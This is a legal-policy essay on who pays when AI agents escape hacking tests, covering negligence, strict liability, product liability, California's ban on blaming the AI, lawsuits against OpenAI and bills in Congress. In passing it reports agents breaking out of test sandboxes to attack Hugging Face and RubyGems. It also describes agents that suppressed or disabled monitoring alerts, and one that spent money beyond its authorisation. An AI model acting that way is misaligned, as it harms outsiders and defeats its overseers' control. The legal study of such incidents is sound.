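Testing an unreleased model's hacking skill also easily meets the second condition, because few organisations do it. Everyday chatbot use fails both conditions, because helping someone write a letter creates no highly significant risk of physical harm and vast numbers of people use chatbots. The Third Restatement's commentary says that an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it out, and gives the example of supplying electricity, where the wires run to almost every building. A developer might therefore argue that all its work is in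 common usage. That argument works for AI in general, but not for switching off a model's safeguards and telling it to hack.

Ramakrishnan expects the second condition to become harder to meet as more developers, including some outside the United States, build models with dangerous abilities. He also notes that courts have generally applied this rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. OpenAI was using its own model in July, but the rule would be less likely to apply to a developer that sold the retailer its ordering agent. The agent may also soon be too ordinary to qualify.

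### Whether to run the test at all

Economists have another argument for strict liability. The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to a shop instead of a short one endangers more pedestrians, but few courts would call that choice negligent if the driver was careful. If drivers had to pay for every accident, they would take the long route only when it was worth the extra danger. Shavell therefore thinks it is a mistake to restrict strict liability to uncommon activities.

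Weil applies this to AI. He observes that after a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. He expects courts to likewise examine AI developers' precautions but not their decision to train or deploy a system that nobody fully understands.

After the pause in the invented example from negligence law, there is still a 1% chance of an escape that would cost outsiders $500 million, an expected loss of $5 million. The only further control costs more than it saves. Suppose resuming the test is worth $3.5 million to the developer. If the developer has to pay only for carelessness, it resumes the test, because it has taken every precaution the court will require and expects to pay nothing. If it is strictly liable, it cancels the test, because it expects to pay $5 million in damages, more than the test is worth.

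Ramakrishnan argues that the decision to go ahead with an activity can itself be negligent. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take, and a remark by Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's highest court, that people should not play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. A court could apply the same reasoning to the test. Under the Hand formula, resuming it is negligent because cancelling it would cost the developer $3.5 million, less than the $5 million expected loss it would spare outsiders.

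| Rule | What the developer expects to pay if it resumes | Does it resume? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the court looks only at precautions | Nothing | Yes |
| Negligence, if the court also judges the decision to resume | $5 million | No |
| Strict liability | $5 million | No |
| Strict liability, if the developer has only $200 million | $2 million | Yes |

The two rules can therefore lead to the same result, but under the broader kind of negligence, a jury has to estimate what the test was worth, and the developer has an incentive to exaggerate. Under strict liability, the developer makes that estimate privately and loses money if it gets it wrong. Ramakrishnan is persuasive about the release of an obviously dangerous model, which a jury would probably condemn, but less so about research, whose value outsiders can seldom judge.

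Strict liability is limited because a developer cannot lose more than it has. In the last row of the table, a developer with $200 million faces an expected loss of only 1% of that, or $2 million, which is less than the test is worth. One answer is to require developers to carry insurance, as nuclear operators must.

### Weil, Porcaro and Ohm

Supporters of strict liability for AI disagree about who should pay and for what. The idea had gained a lot of ground by October, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). At the September hearing, Senator Hawley described it as "if you break it, you pay for it" and called it a standard doctrine of American law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), although the standard doctrine in accident law is negligence.

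Weil thinks that following best practice is not enough when nobody has solved the underlying technical problem. A developer might use the best available safeguards and still have a model that could shut down a city's power grid. The responsible choice may then be to wait. He wants the developer to bear the cost of that danger because it knows more than any regulator about what its model can do.

Weil also proposes using punitive damages to cover disasters too large for any company to pay for. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a much greater danger, the court would add damages for the disaster that could have happened. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and 1,000 near misses occur for each one. Adding $1 billion to the damages in every near miss would make developers pay the full expected cost in advance. Weil accepts that his proposal fails if near misses are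 rare. If only ten occur for each disaster, the court would have to add $100 billion each time, which would ruin most developers.

The July break-in looks like a near miss of this kind, but a court would struggle to estimate the harm it might have caused. To award punitive damages, the court would also have to extend existing law, which generally reserves them for malice or reckless indifference. It is unclear whether OpenAI's decision to restart its tests was reckless.

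Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, makes a more modest case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). He compares advanced AI to blasting and handling nuclear waste, where some danger remains after every precaution. He suggests that a victim might be able to recover the full loss from either the company hosting a model or the person using it. Judges and juries would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care required.

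Porcaro calls the OpenAI incident a "perfect example" because the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards. But missing safeguards are evidence of carelessness, which negligence law already covers. To support his argument, he needs cases where the developer had good safeguards and the model escaped anyway. The September escape at OpenAI comes closer because the company had tightened its controls by then, although its automatic shutdown still failed.

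Strict liability would still make it much easier for OpenAI's victims to prove their case. Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in, not that a proper investigation in June or July would have prevented it. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. That helps a victim with strong evidence of carelessness, but not one with weak evidence of both carelessness and causation.

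Paul Ohm's proposal for strict liability covers only death and serious physical injury. For other harm, LaCasse reported, Ohm suggested changing the federal anti-hacking law so that people could sue developers and deployers for damages and losses when an agent attacks. In an earlier statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Mackenzie Arnold recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Congress has already imposed strict liability on companies that release hazardous chemicals into the environment. Most of the 2026 incidents would fall outside both strict liability proposals, because nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed.

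### Break-ins that injure nobody

Porcaro concedes that his argument may fail in court, because judges have traditionally identified these activities by their risk of injury and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. Hugging Face might therefore get no more from strict liability than from negligence.

He thinks courts could stretch the rule, especially where a cyberattack also threatens physical harm, and that state legislatures could change it. They would have to be careful, because unlimited liability for financial loss worries courts even when the defendant was careless, and more so when the defendant did nothing wrong. If an escaped model took a payment system offline for a day, a careful developer might owe money to every shop that lost a sale.

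A legislature could avoid this by making developers strictly liable only to the organisations whose systems the model entered, and only for what those organisations spent on investigation, repairs and warning their users. Those costs follow directly from the escape, and the number of claimants is limited. Such a rule would have covered Hugging Face's main losses without making OpenAI pay everyone who was inconvenienced.

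### Useful tests and open models

The invented example also supports Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability discourages useful work. Suppose the test would teach other organisations how to defend themselves, and that this knowledge is worth $4 million to them. The test is now worth $7.5 million in total, more than the $5 million expected loss, but a strictly liable developer still cancels it because it would bear the loss without receiving the $4 million.

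An English judge dismissed this kind of worry in *Powell v Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine set fire to a farmer's hay. He said that if the profit from a dangerous machine could not cover the damage, the machine was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". That rule is too harsh when a machine benefits people who do not pay for it. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

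Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefit. In the example, a subsidy of just over $1.5 million would be enough to make the developer run the test. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could calculate such subsidies for a technology with so many uses. He adds that even a generously subsidised developer would want its model to refuse harmless requests for computer code if it had to pay whenever someone misused the code. This is a good objection to strict liability for everything a released model does, but a test is a single project with a budget, and a government that wants the results can help pay for it.

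Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, warned that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil replies that liability would slow developers down only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when they should slow down. He favours subsidies, as Shavell does, for benefits that reach neither the developer nor its customers. A small company would certainly find it harder to pay for the damage from a large escape, but that also means that people harmed by an escape during its tests are the most at risk of going uncompensated.

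The objection is strongest for open-weight models. If a developer had to pay for all the harm done with copies it no longer controls, it might stop publishing its weights, and independent researchers would then be unable to study them. Kahn lists damage to open-source AI among the drawbacks of strict liability. He also warns that the rule might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

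Strict liability could favour open-weight release over hosting, even though open-weight release is riskier. Ramakrishnan explains that a developer that hosts its own model keeps records that can link its model to an attack, but victims may never learn which open-weight model an attacker used. Negligence partly offsets this advantage, because publishing the weights without good reason can itself count against the developer.

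Limiting strict liability to escapes, and to whoever was running the system, would remove much of this difficulty. Negligence law would still govern the publishing of weights, but a developer would have to pay when a system escaped from a test the developer was running. Ramakrishnan's strongest examples concern misuse. In one, a model teaches a beginner to program so well that he learns to break into databases. It would be odd to make the developer pay for that, but this is no reason to excuse OpenAI from paying for what its own agents did to Hugging Face.

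Under a rule for escapes, courts also don't have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan asks how a court should classify a model that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or one that can find them only in simple code. A court could more easily decide whether a company was running a hacking test with safeguards off and a route out of the test environment.

### How people behaved

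Critics also object that strict liability takes no account of how anyone behaved. A developer that checked every connection would pay the same for an escape as one that ignored three warnings, although it should have fewer escapes to pay for. In a negligence case, the victim's lawyers have to find out who knew what, and the publicity can hurt a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan reports that such investigations have probably helped expose dangerous products in other industries. If OpenAI had to pay Hugging Face automatically, perhaps nobody would question the staff who restarted the tests.

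Ramakrishnan does not think this settles the matter, because victims still have a reason to look for fault. Proving serious carelessness can win them punitive damages and may lead a jury to award more for suffering. They can also usually claim under both rules in the same lawsuit. The risk is greater when a company pays quickly in return for the victim's silence. The disclosure duties in California and New York would only partly prevent this.

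He is more worried about disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion with the first release and $5 trillion with the second, but the second is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had acted reasonably, which would save it from bankruptcy.

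This is an advantage of negligence, but only if the company expects a jury to be that understanding after a trillion-dollar disaster. It matters little for escapes like those of 2026, because the leading developers could easily pay the costs.

### Product liability as a middle position

Product liability is generally stricter than negligence, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective. American courts use two main tests for a defective design. A design is defective under the first if the product was less safe than consumers would expect, and under the second if the design's risks outweighed its benefits. The second test is close to the negligence test of whether the maker took reasonable care. In California, once a victim shows that the design caused the harm, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

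Ramakrishnan notes that a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major case of its kind, although whether AI systems generally count as products remains unsettled. Even if other courts agree, some containment failures are not defects in a model. If an employee failed to monitor customers' use of a model as they should have, the model may still be exactly as its developer designed it. American product liability would also not cover a model that nobody had sold or distributed.

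The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist's open-weight model would normally be exempt, but a company might be liable for one it released as part of its business.

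The directive also helps victims who lack access to the developer's internal evidence. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to do so, or if the product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use. The second presumption resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants for negligence, except that the company cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful.

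The capability gap could still provide a defence. A company does not have to pay if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, so a developer might argue that nobody could have discovered a particular tendency in its model. EU countries can remove this defence in some circumstances. The test is knowledge in the field as a whole, not the company's own knowledge. The relevant period also includes the time the product remains under the company's control, so a developer that hosts its model has to keep up with what others discover after release.

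Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm. These include death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. If an escaped agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim, but Hugging Face and the companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered would not.

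A developer that never released its model has another defence, because it does not have to pay if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. But putting a product into service includes the first commercial use in the EU of a product that has not been sold, and the directive counts a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer. A developer whose European staff used an unreleased model to run part of the business might therefore be covered by the directive. A developer that only tested such a model could argue that testing is not use, and courts have not settled the question. If the test took place in the United States and nobody had used the model in Europe, the directive would probably not apply, even if the model escaped and deleted a European's photographs.

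## Dividing responsibility when the system acts on its own or in someone else's hands

Whether or not the law requires fault, a developer can argue that someone or something else caused the harm. It might say that a criminal misused its model, that a testing firm left a machine online, or that the model did something nobody asked for. Courts deal with such arguments partly through the idea of an intervening act, a later act by someone else that may break the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm.

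### Can a model's own choice break the link?

If a shop sells a hammer and the buyer uses it to break into a house, the shop does not have to pay for the burglary. The buyer freely chose to commit it, and the shop had no reason to expect it. A hotel clerk who hands a guest's room key to a stranger is more likely to be held liable if the stranger then robs the guest. Hotels guard their keys to prevent theft, so the risk of theft is what made handing over the key careless. American courts generally hold that the stranger's crime does not break the causal link between the clerk's carelessness and the guest's loss.

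A developer might try to put its own model in the place of the burglar:

1. A free choice by someone else can break the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm.
2. An AI agent that attacks a company without being told to has made such a choice.
3. Therefore, the agent's choice can break the link between the developer and the harm.

The second premise is doubtful. When a burglar's choice breaks the causal link, the victim can still sue the burglar. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so if its choices broke the link, victims would have fewer people to sue as systems became more independent.

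The developer could reply that a freak storm sometimes excuses a careless defendant, even though nobody can sue the weather. This argument is better because it depends on how unforeseeable the event was, not on treating the model as a person. But it fails when the event is the danger the defendant was supposed to guard against. A sandbox for hacking tests exists to stop the model from hacking outsiders, so the developer can hardly call such a hack unforeseeable. The developer of a translation program that began hacking banks would have a stronger case.

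The law requires only that the developer could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the agent's particular steps. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that such foreseeability may establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not settle how a court should divide the fault among several parties.

### The boys on Brownsea Island

The closest precedent on guarding agents that make their own choices is an English case about young offenders. In September 1962, three officers took a group of them to work on Brownsea Island. According to the claim, the officers went to bed and left the boys unsupervised, although some had escaped from custody before. Seven boys got away during the night, took a yacht and crashed it into another, which they then boarded and damaged further. The second yacht's owners sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers.

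In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), Britain's highest court held by four to one that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care. The court was deciding a preliminary question on assumed facts, so it did not find that the officers had been careless. Lord Reid thought that a third party's crime would usually break the causal link unless it was "very likely to happen". He thought this case could meet that test because boys escaping from an island at night would need a boat. Later English judges have differed over whether the test should be so strict.

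Under Lord Reid's test, OpenAI's position changed over the summer. Before the late-May warning, it could have argued that a break-in at another company was possible but not very likely. By the time it restarted its tests on 7 July, agents had reached the internet without permission and taken control of shared software, so another escape was much more likely. Whether an attack on an outsider was very likely would still be open to dispute.

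Lord Diplock limited the duty to people whose property the boys were likely to steal or damage while escaping. On his approach, the Home Office would not have had to compensate someone one of the boys burgled on the mainland months later. An agent on the internet is not limited to nearby targets as the escaping boys were, so a court could instead ask which organisations it was likely to attack in pursuit of its task. Many AI developers rely on Hugging Face, so it was a more likely target than a hospital.

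Several differences between the two cases make the developer's position worse. The yacht's owners could have sued the boys, but no one can sue a model. The Home Office had not created the boys or shaped their characters, whereas a developer trains its model. The officers gave the boys some freedom because it might help reform them, which benefits everyone. A hacking test may benefit the public too, but the developer usually runs it partly for its own business.

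Lord Reid rejected the Home Office's argument that liability would make officers too timid to do their jobs, saying that public servants were "made of sterner stuff". AI companies similarly argue that liability would hinder innovation, and this deserves about the same answer when the precaution is watching a test or keeping it paused.

English decisions do not bind American courts, but American law has a similar rule. Someone who takes charge of a person they know to be dangerous must take reasonable care to control that person. A model is not a person, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover AI. That seems a small step, because the duty depends on knowing about the danger and having control over its source.

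### California's ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (AB 316) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*, so it was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

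The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* leaves the defendant free to present:

1. Any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability.
2. Evidence that another person or entity shares the fault.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, the section would affect OpenAI's likely arguments as follows.

| OpenAI's argument | Could it make this argument? |
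|---|---|
| The agents decided to attack on their own, so they caused the harm and we did not. | No |
| No reasonable company would have foreseen an attack on an outsider. | Yes |
| The agents would have broken in even if we had paused the tests for longer. | Yes |
| Another company's carelessness contributed to the harm. | Yes |

The legislature added the wording about defences late. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that a court might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even where it was relevant to foreseeability or other people's fault. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records an amendment on 2 September 2025 that clarified the point.

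The same analysis found no defendant who had succeeded by blaming an autonomous AI. It gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02 in damages and fees.

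The section therefore bars an argument that courts would probably have rejected anyway. It is still useful, because a company can no longer litigate that argument for years. But it does not impose strict liability, and the claimant still has to prove every part of the case. Yao adds that the section does not settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

The line between autonomy and foreseeability may also be hard to draw. A developer might tell a jury that its model behaved in a way nobody could have predicted, which sounds like an argument about both. A court could separate the two by looking at the evidence. What staff knew and what earlier tests had shown are evidence about foreseeability. If the company offers only the model's independence, the section should exclude the argument.

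### Two lawsuits over Hugging Face

Two claimants, neither of them Hugging Face, have sued OpenAI over the July break-in. The public interest group LASST filed the first suit in San Francisco on 29 September. According to a CNBC report that Constantin cites, the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge a business practice because it violates another law, in this case the state's anti-hacking statute. Private claimants cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST seeks only an injunction. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hoped it would lead the whole industry to change how it develops AI.

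LASST first has to show that it has the right to sue, since the agents did not attack it. A private claimant under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the hack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), though money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. LASST also has to persuade the court that OpenAI's agents will probably do something similar again, because an injunction cannot undo a past break-in. As evidence, LASST cites incidents that came to light after July, including a May attack on RubyGems, a site where programmers share software.

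OpenAI denies that the suit has merit, but it acknowledged that the break-in was serious and said it had taken several actions in response.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit in the same court on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls this a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. He also alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive, which would violate the Unfair Competition Law.

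The state does not have to show that it lost money. It wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, along with fines of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. The fines would come to $1.75 million if the court counted each of the 700 agents that joined the attack as a violation, and $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users.

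California courts have applied public nuisance law to dangerous business practices before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was hazardous. Courts in other states have been more cautious, and Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to the marketing of opioids. If the paint case is a guide, Bonta has to prove that OpenAI knew about the hazard, which is easier than proving that anyone knew the agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

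Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. How strongly this shows that OpenAI could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack depends on how many of those events it knew about before July. The attack on RubyGems happened in May but came to light only after the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had not noticed that attack, the state would have to argue that it should have.

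Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He is in effect using OpenAI's own research against it, since a developer that has publicly described the capability gap between its models and its monitors can't easily claim to be surprised by it. However, companies may publish less of this research if it ends up in complaints against them.

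OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Whether other labs share the problem is relevant to whether OpenAI acted reasonably, but *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a whole industry can be careless. Pointing to other labs is also a weak answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI itself promised.

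Both suits are at an early stage, with no reported ruling in either.

### Hacking laws and the missing intent

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. California's anti-hacking statute covers people who do so knowingly, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. These laws fit cases in which the person who gains access also knows it is unauthorised. At OpenAI, the agents gained access, and no evidence so far shows that any employee knew at the time.

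LASST offers the court two ways around this problem. It alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI is responsible for their conduct. Some agents did write in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But courts attribute knowledge to a company based on what its staff and others who legally act for it know. According to the American Law Institute's summary of that area of law, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. A court would have to depart from this to treat what a model wrote as something OpenAI knew.

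The alternative is that OpenAI's employees or officers knew or were wilfully blind. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires more than recklessness. A person must believe that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. If California's courts apply a similar test, the restart on 7 July may not meet it, because leaders who never heard about a warning did not deliberately avoid it. The restart could meet the test if internal documents show that someone chose not to ask.

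Section 1714.46 does not help LASST with this. It stops a defendant from blaming the AI, but a claimant who relies on a law that requires knowledge must still prove that someone had that knowledge.

Requiring knowledge can also favour a company that doesn't monitor its tests live, since its staff may not know about an attack until it's over. Negligence law avoids this result because liability depends on what staff should have known, but the federal Act expressly bars suits under it over negligently designed software. As a result, the Act, which is the main federal law on break-ins, largely doesn't cover unintended ones.

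### A developer and its tester

If one of the companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered sued both Anthropic and Irregular, the two defendants could blame each other for the misunderstanding that left the test machines online. The law has well-developed rules for this situation because courts often hear cases in which two careless parties caused the same injury, such as two drivers who hit a pedestrian.

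Suppose the victim spent $1 million on investigation and repairs, and a jury found the developer 70% at fault and the tester 30%. In some American states, each would pay only its own share, so the victim would lose $300,000 if the tester went bankrupt. In California, the victim could collect the whole $1 million in economic losses from either company, which could then try to recover the other's share. California's rule is fairer because the victim had no part in choosing the tester and could not have known whether it was solvent.

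The two companies can agree by contract who ultimately bears the cost, but they cannot take away the victim's claim. The contract can also affect who was careless. If the tester had promised in writing to isolate the machines and confirmed that it had done so, the developer would have had better grounds for relying on it. But checking a connection takes so little effort that a developer about to run a hacking model with its safeguards off should probably still do it.

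Only Anthropic had trained the models, and it later found that they had kept attacking despite signs that the targets were real. A jury could therefore reasonably give Anthropic the larger share of responsibility, even if it blamed the two companies equally for the open connection.

### A developer and its business customer

Responsibility is harder to divide when a retailer's ordering agent breaks into a supplier's computers, because the developer and the retailer each control something the other does not. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the retailer had authorised.

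Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who in 2026 asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised it to approach people, but not to spend that much. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

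Yao compares an agent's most extreme departures from its task to an employee's "frolic". An employer must usually pay if a delivery driver hits someone on the delivery route or after a short detour for coffee, but may escape liability if the driver has abandoned the job to visit a friend in another town. Similarly, a customer might not be liable for an agent that had completely abandoned its task. Yao also looks to strict product liability in such cases.

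The analogy works better for a customer than for a developer running its own test. A victim can still sue a driver who goes off on a frolic but can't sue an agent, so someone else has to be the defendant. The developer is the natural choice because it built the agent. OpenAI was both employer and developer in July, so arguing that its agents were on a frolic would not help it.

The log would matter a great deal in the retailer's case because it would show what the retailer told the agent to do. An instruction to order stock from approved suppliers does not authorise a break-in, and neither does one to get the stock by Friday, whatever it takes. The second instruction does make the retailer look careless, though, if the agent also had access to tools it did not need. The table gives the division of responsibility that seems fairest in four versions of the case.

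| What the retailer did | Who should bear most of the loss |
|---|---|
| It followed the developer's instructions and limited the agent's access. | The developer |
| It gave the agent unnecessary access and ignored an alert. | Both |
| It retrained the agent in a way that removed the safeguards. | The retailer |
| It ordered the break-in. | The retailer, and also the developer if its safeguards were unreasonably weak |

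### A developer and a criminal

A developer's argument for an intervening act is strongest when a user sets out to commit a crime, because the user chose freely, knew the act was wrong and can be punished for it. But developers build safeguards partly to prevent misuse, so a crime that reasonable safeguards would have stopped is closer to the hotel key case than to the hammer case.

The developer's knowledge of the particular user matters most here. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law usually imposes no duty to warn strangers about someone else's crimes. One exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's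 highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI can say that it is not a therapist and has hundreds of millions of users. But the duty to warn is only part of the case. If a court found that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooting, OpenAI would have contributed to the danger as well as failed to report it.

A claimant also has to show that the model made a difference. Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of breaking into a bank without a model's help and a 50% chance with it. If he succeeds with its help, there is a 90% chance that he would have failed without it. If he were skilled enough to have a 45% chance without the model, that figure would be only 10%, and a court that asks whether the model probably made the difference would have to answer no.

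The capability gap between leading developers and the rest directly affects whether a victim can prove causation. While only one company's model can provide a certain kind of help, a victim can show that the criminal depended on it. Once several free models can provide the same help, each developer can argue that the criminal would have used another one. All of them could then escape liability, although together they made the crime possible. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation when several careless defendants could each use the others as an excuse.

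### After an open-weight release

A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes, and a developer that hosts its own model can repair it overnight for every customer. After an open-weight release, the developer cannot withdraw or repair the copies people already have, or see how they use them. If it learns about a danger, it can publish a warning and an improved version, but a criminal has no reason to switch to it.

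The developer's duty therefore has to concentrate on the decision to release. Before publishing the weights, the developer should test what the model can do without its safeguards, since some users will certainly remove them. If it knew that removing safeguards was easy and common, it cannot treat their removal as an unforeseeable intervening act. It has a better defence when a user adds a dangerous ability the model lacked, especially if that took a lot of skill and computing power.

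For accidental escapes, most of the responsibility should pass to whoever runs the copy, because that operator decides what the model can reach and can monitor and stop it. The original developer should still answer for any dangerous tendency it knew about and did not disclose.

Victims may find this division unsatisfactory, because an attacker using an open-weight model is often anonymous or has no money, which leaves the developer as the only party that could pay. That is a good reason to set up an insurance scheme or a compensation fund, but not to hold a developer liable for a careful and useful release.

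### Three bills in Congress

Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. MLex's *US Senators Hawley, Durbin introduce bill to classify AI systems as products* (2025) quotes an announcement that compared AI with a defective toy car. It said that if the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker.

Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* would make developers liable for careless design and inadequate warnings. They would also be strictly liable for a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when they sold or distributed it, even if someone misused it in a foreseeable way. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which would remove the limit on negligence claims for purely economic loss. Its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising ability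 was not part of its product.

Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the victim could not collect from the developer, for example because it was bankrupt, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money from it. This protects victims well, but it is too lenient on a retailer that carelessly gives its agent every password, because carelessness is neither modification nor intentional misuse. State law might still hold that retailer liable. The bill would also prevent developers from using contracts to escape their liability.

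Developers of open-weight models would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But a modification counts as substantial only if the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Developers generally expect some users to remove safeguards, so the exception may protect them less than it first appears.

The bill would do little about the July break-in. Its tests for defective design apply at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI had not released the research model that led the attack. The bill also gives attorneys general and individuals the right to sue, so as worded it might not let a company such as Hugging Face bring its own claim.

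Hawley's more recent bill with Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, targets hacking directly. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* quotes Hawley calling both OpenAI's test and the company's reported failure to act on what it discovered "reckless". The bill would in effect penalise reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. Because it would amend the anti-hacking law, it could apply to a break-in that nobody intended, whether or not anyone has sold the model.

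*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make both groups criminally as well as civilly liable. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, but the bill reportedly also covers developers who only should have known that their agent could hack. That standard is reasonable for compensation but harsh for prison, especially when poor communication meant that no single employee had all the warnings.

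Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released as a draft on 7 October, concentrates on damages for people harmed by AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Of the three, it most closely fits the position of an outsider such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI. Its focus on developers would not by itself settle how much a careless customer should pay.

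The two Senate bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Relying on the law that already exists

The Trump administration would rather use existing liability law than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, both argue that existing law would work better, Eastland reported. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. Bessent insists that the government will not shield AI companies from liability, telling them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

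There is a good case for this position, since negligence law already covers unreleased models, adapts to new facts and does not require officials to predict which precautions will matter. Bessent is also right that a government approval scheme could let companies avoid paying victims by showing that they had followed the rules. But regulation need not have that effect, since courts usually treat compliance as only part of reasonable care.

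Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that they worry it may not cover rogue agents at all. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. The Justice Department would face the same difficulty as LASST if it used the federal hacking law, and in a criminal case it would have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

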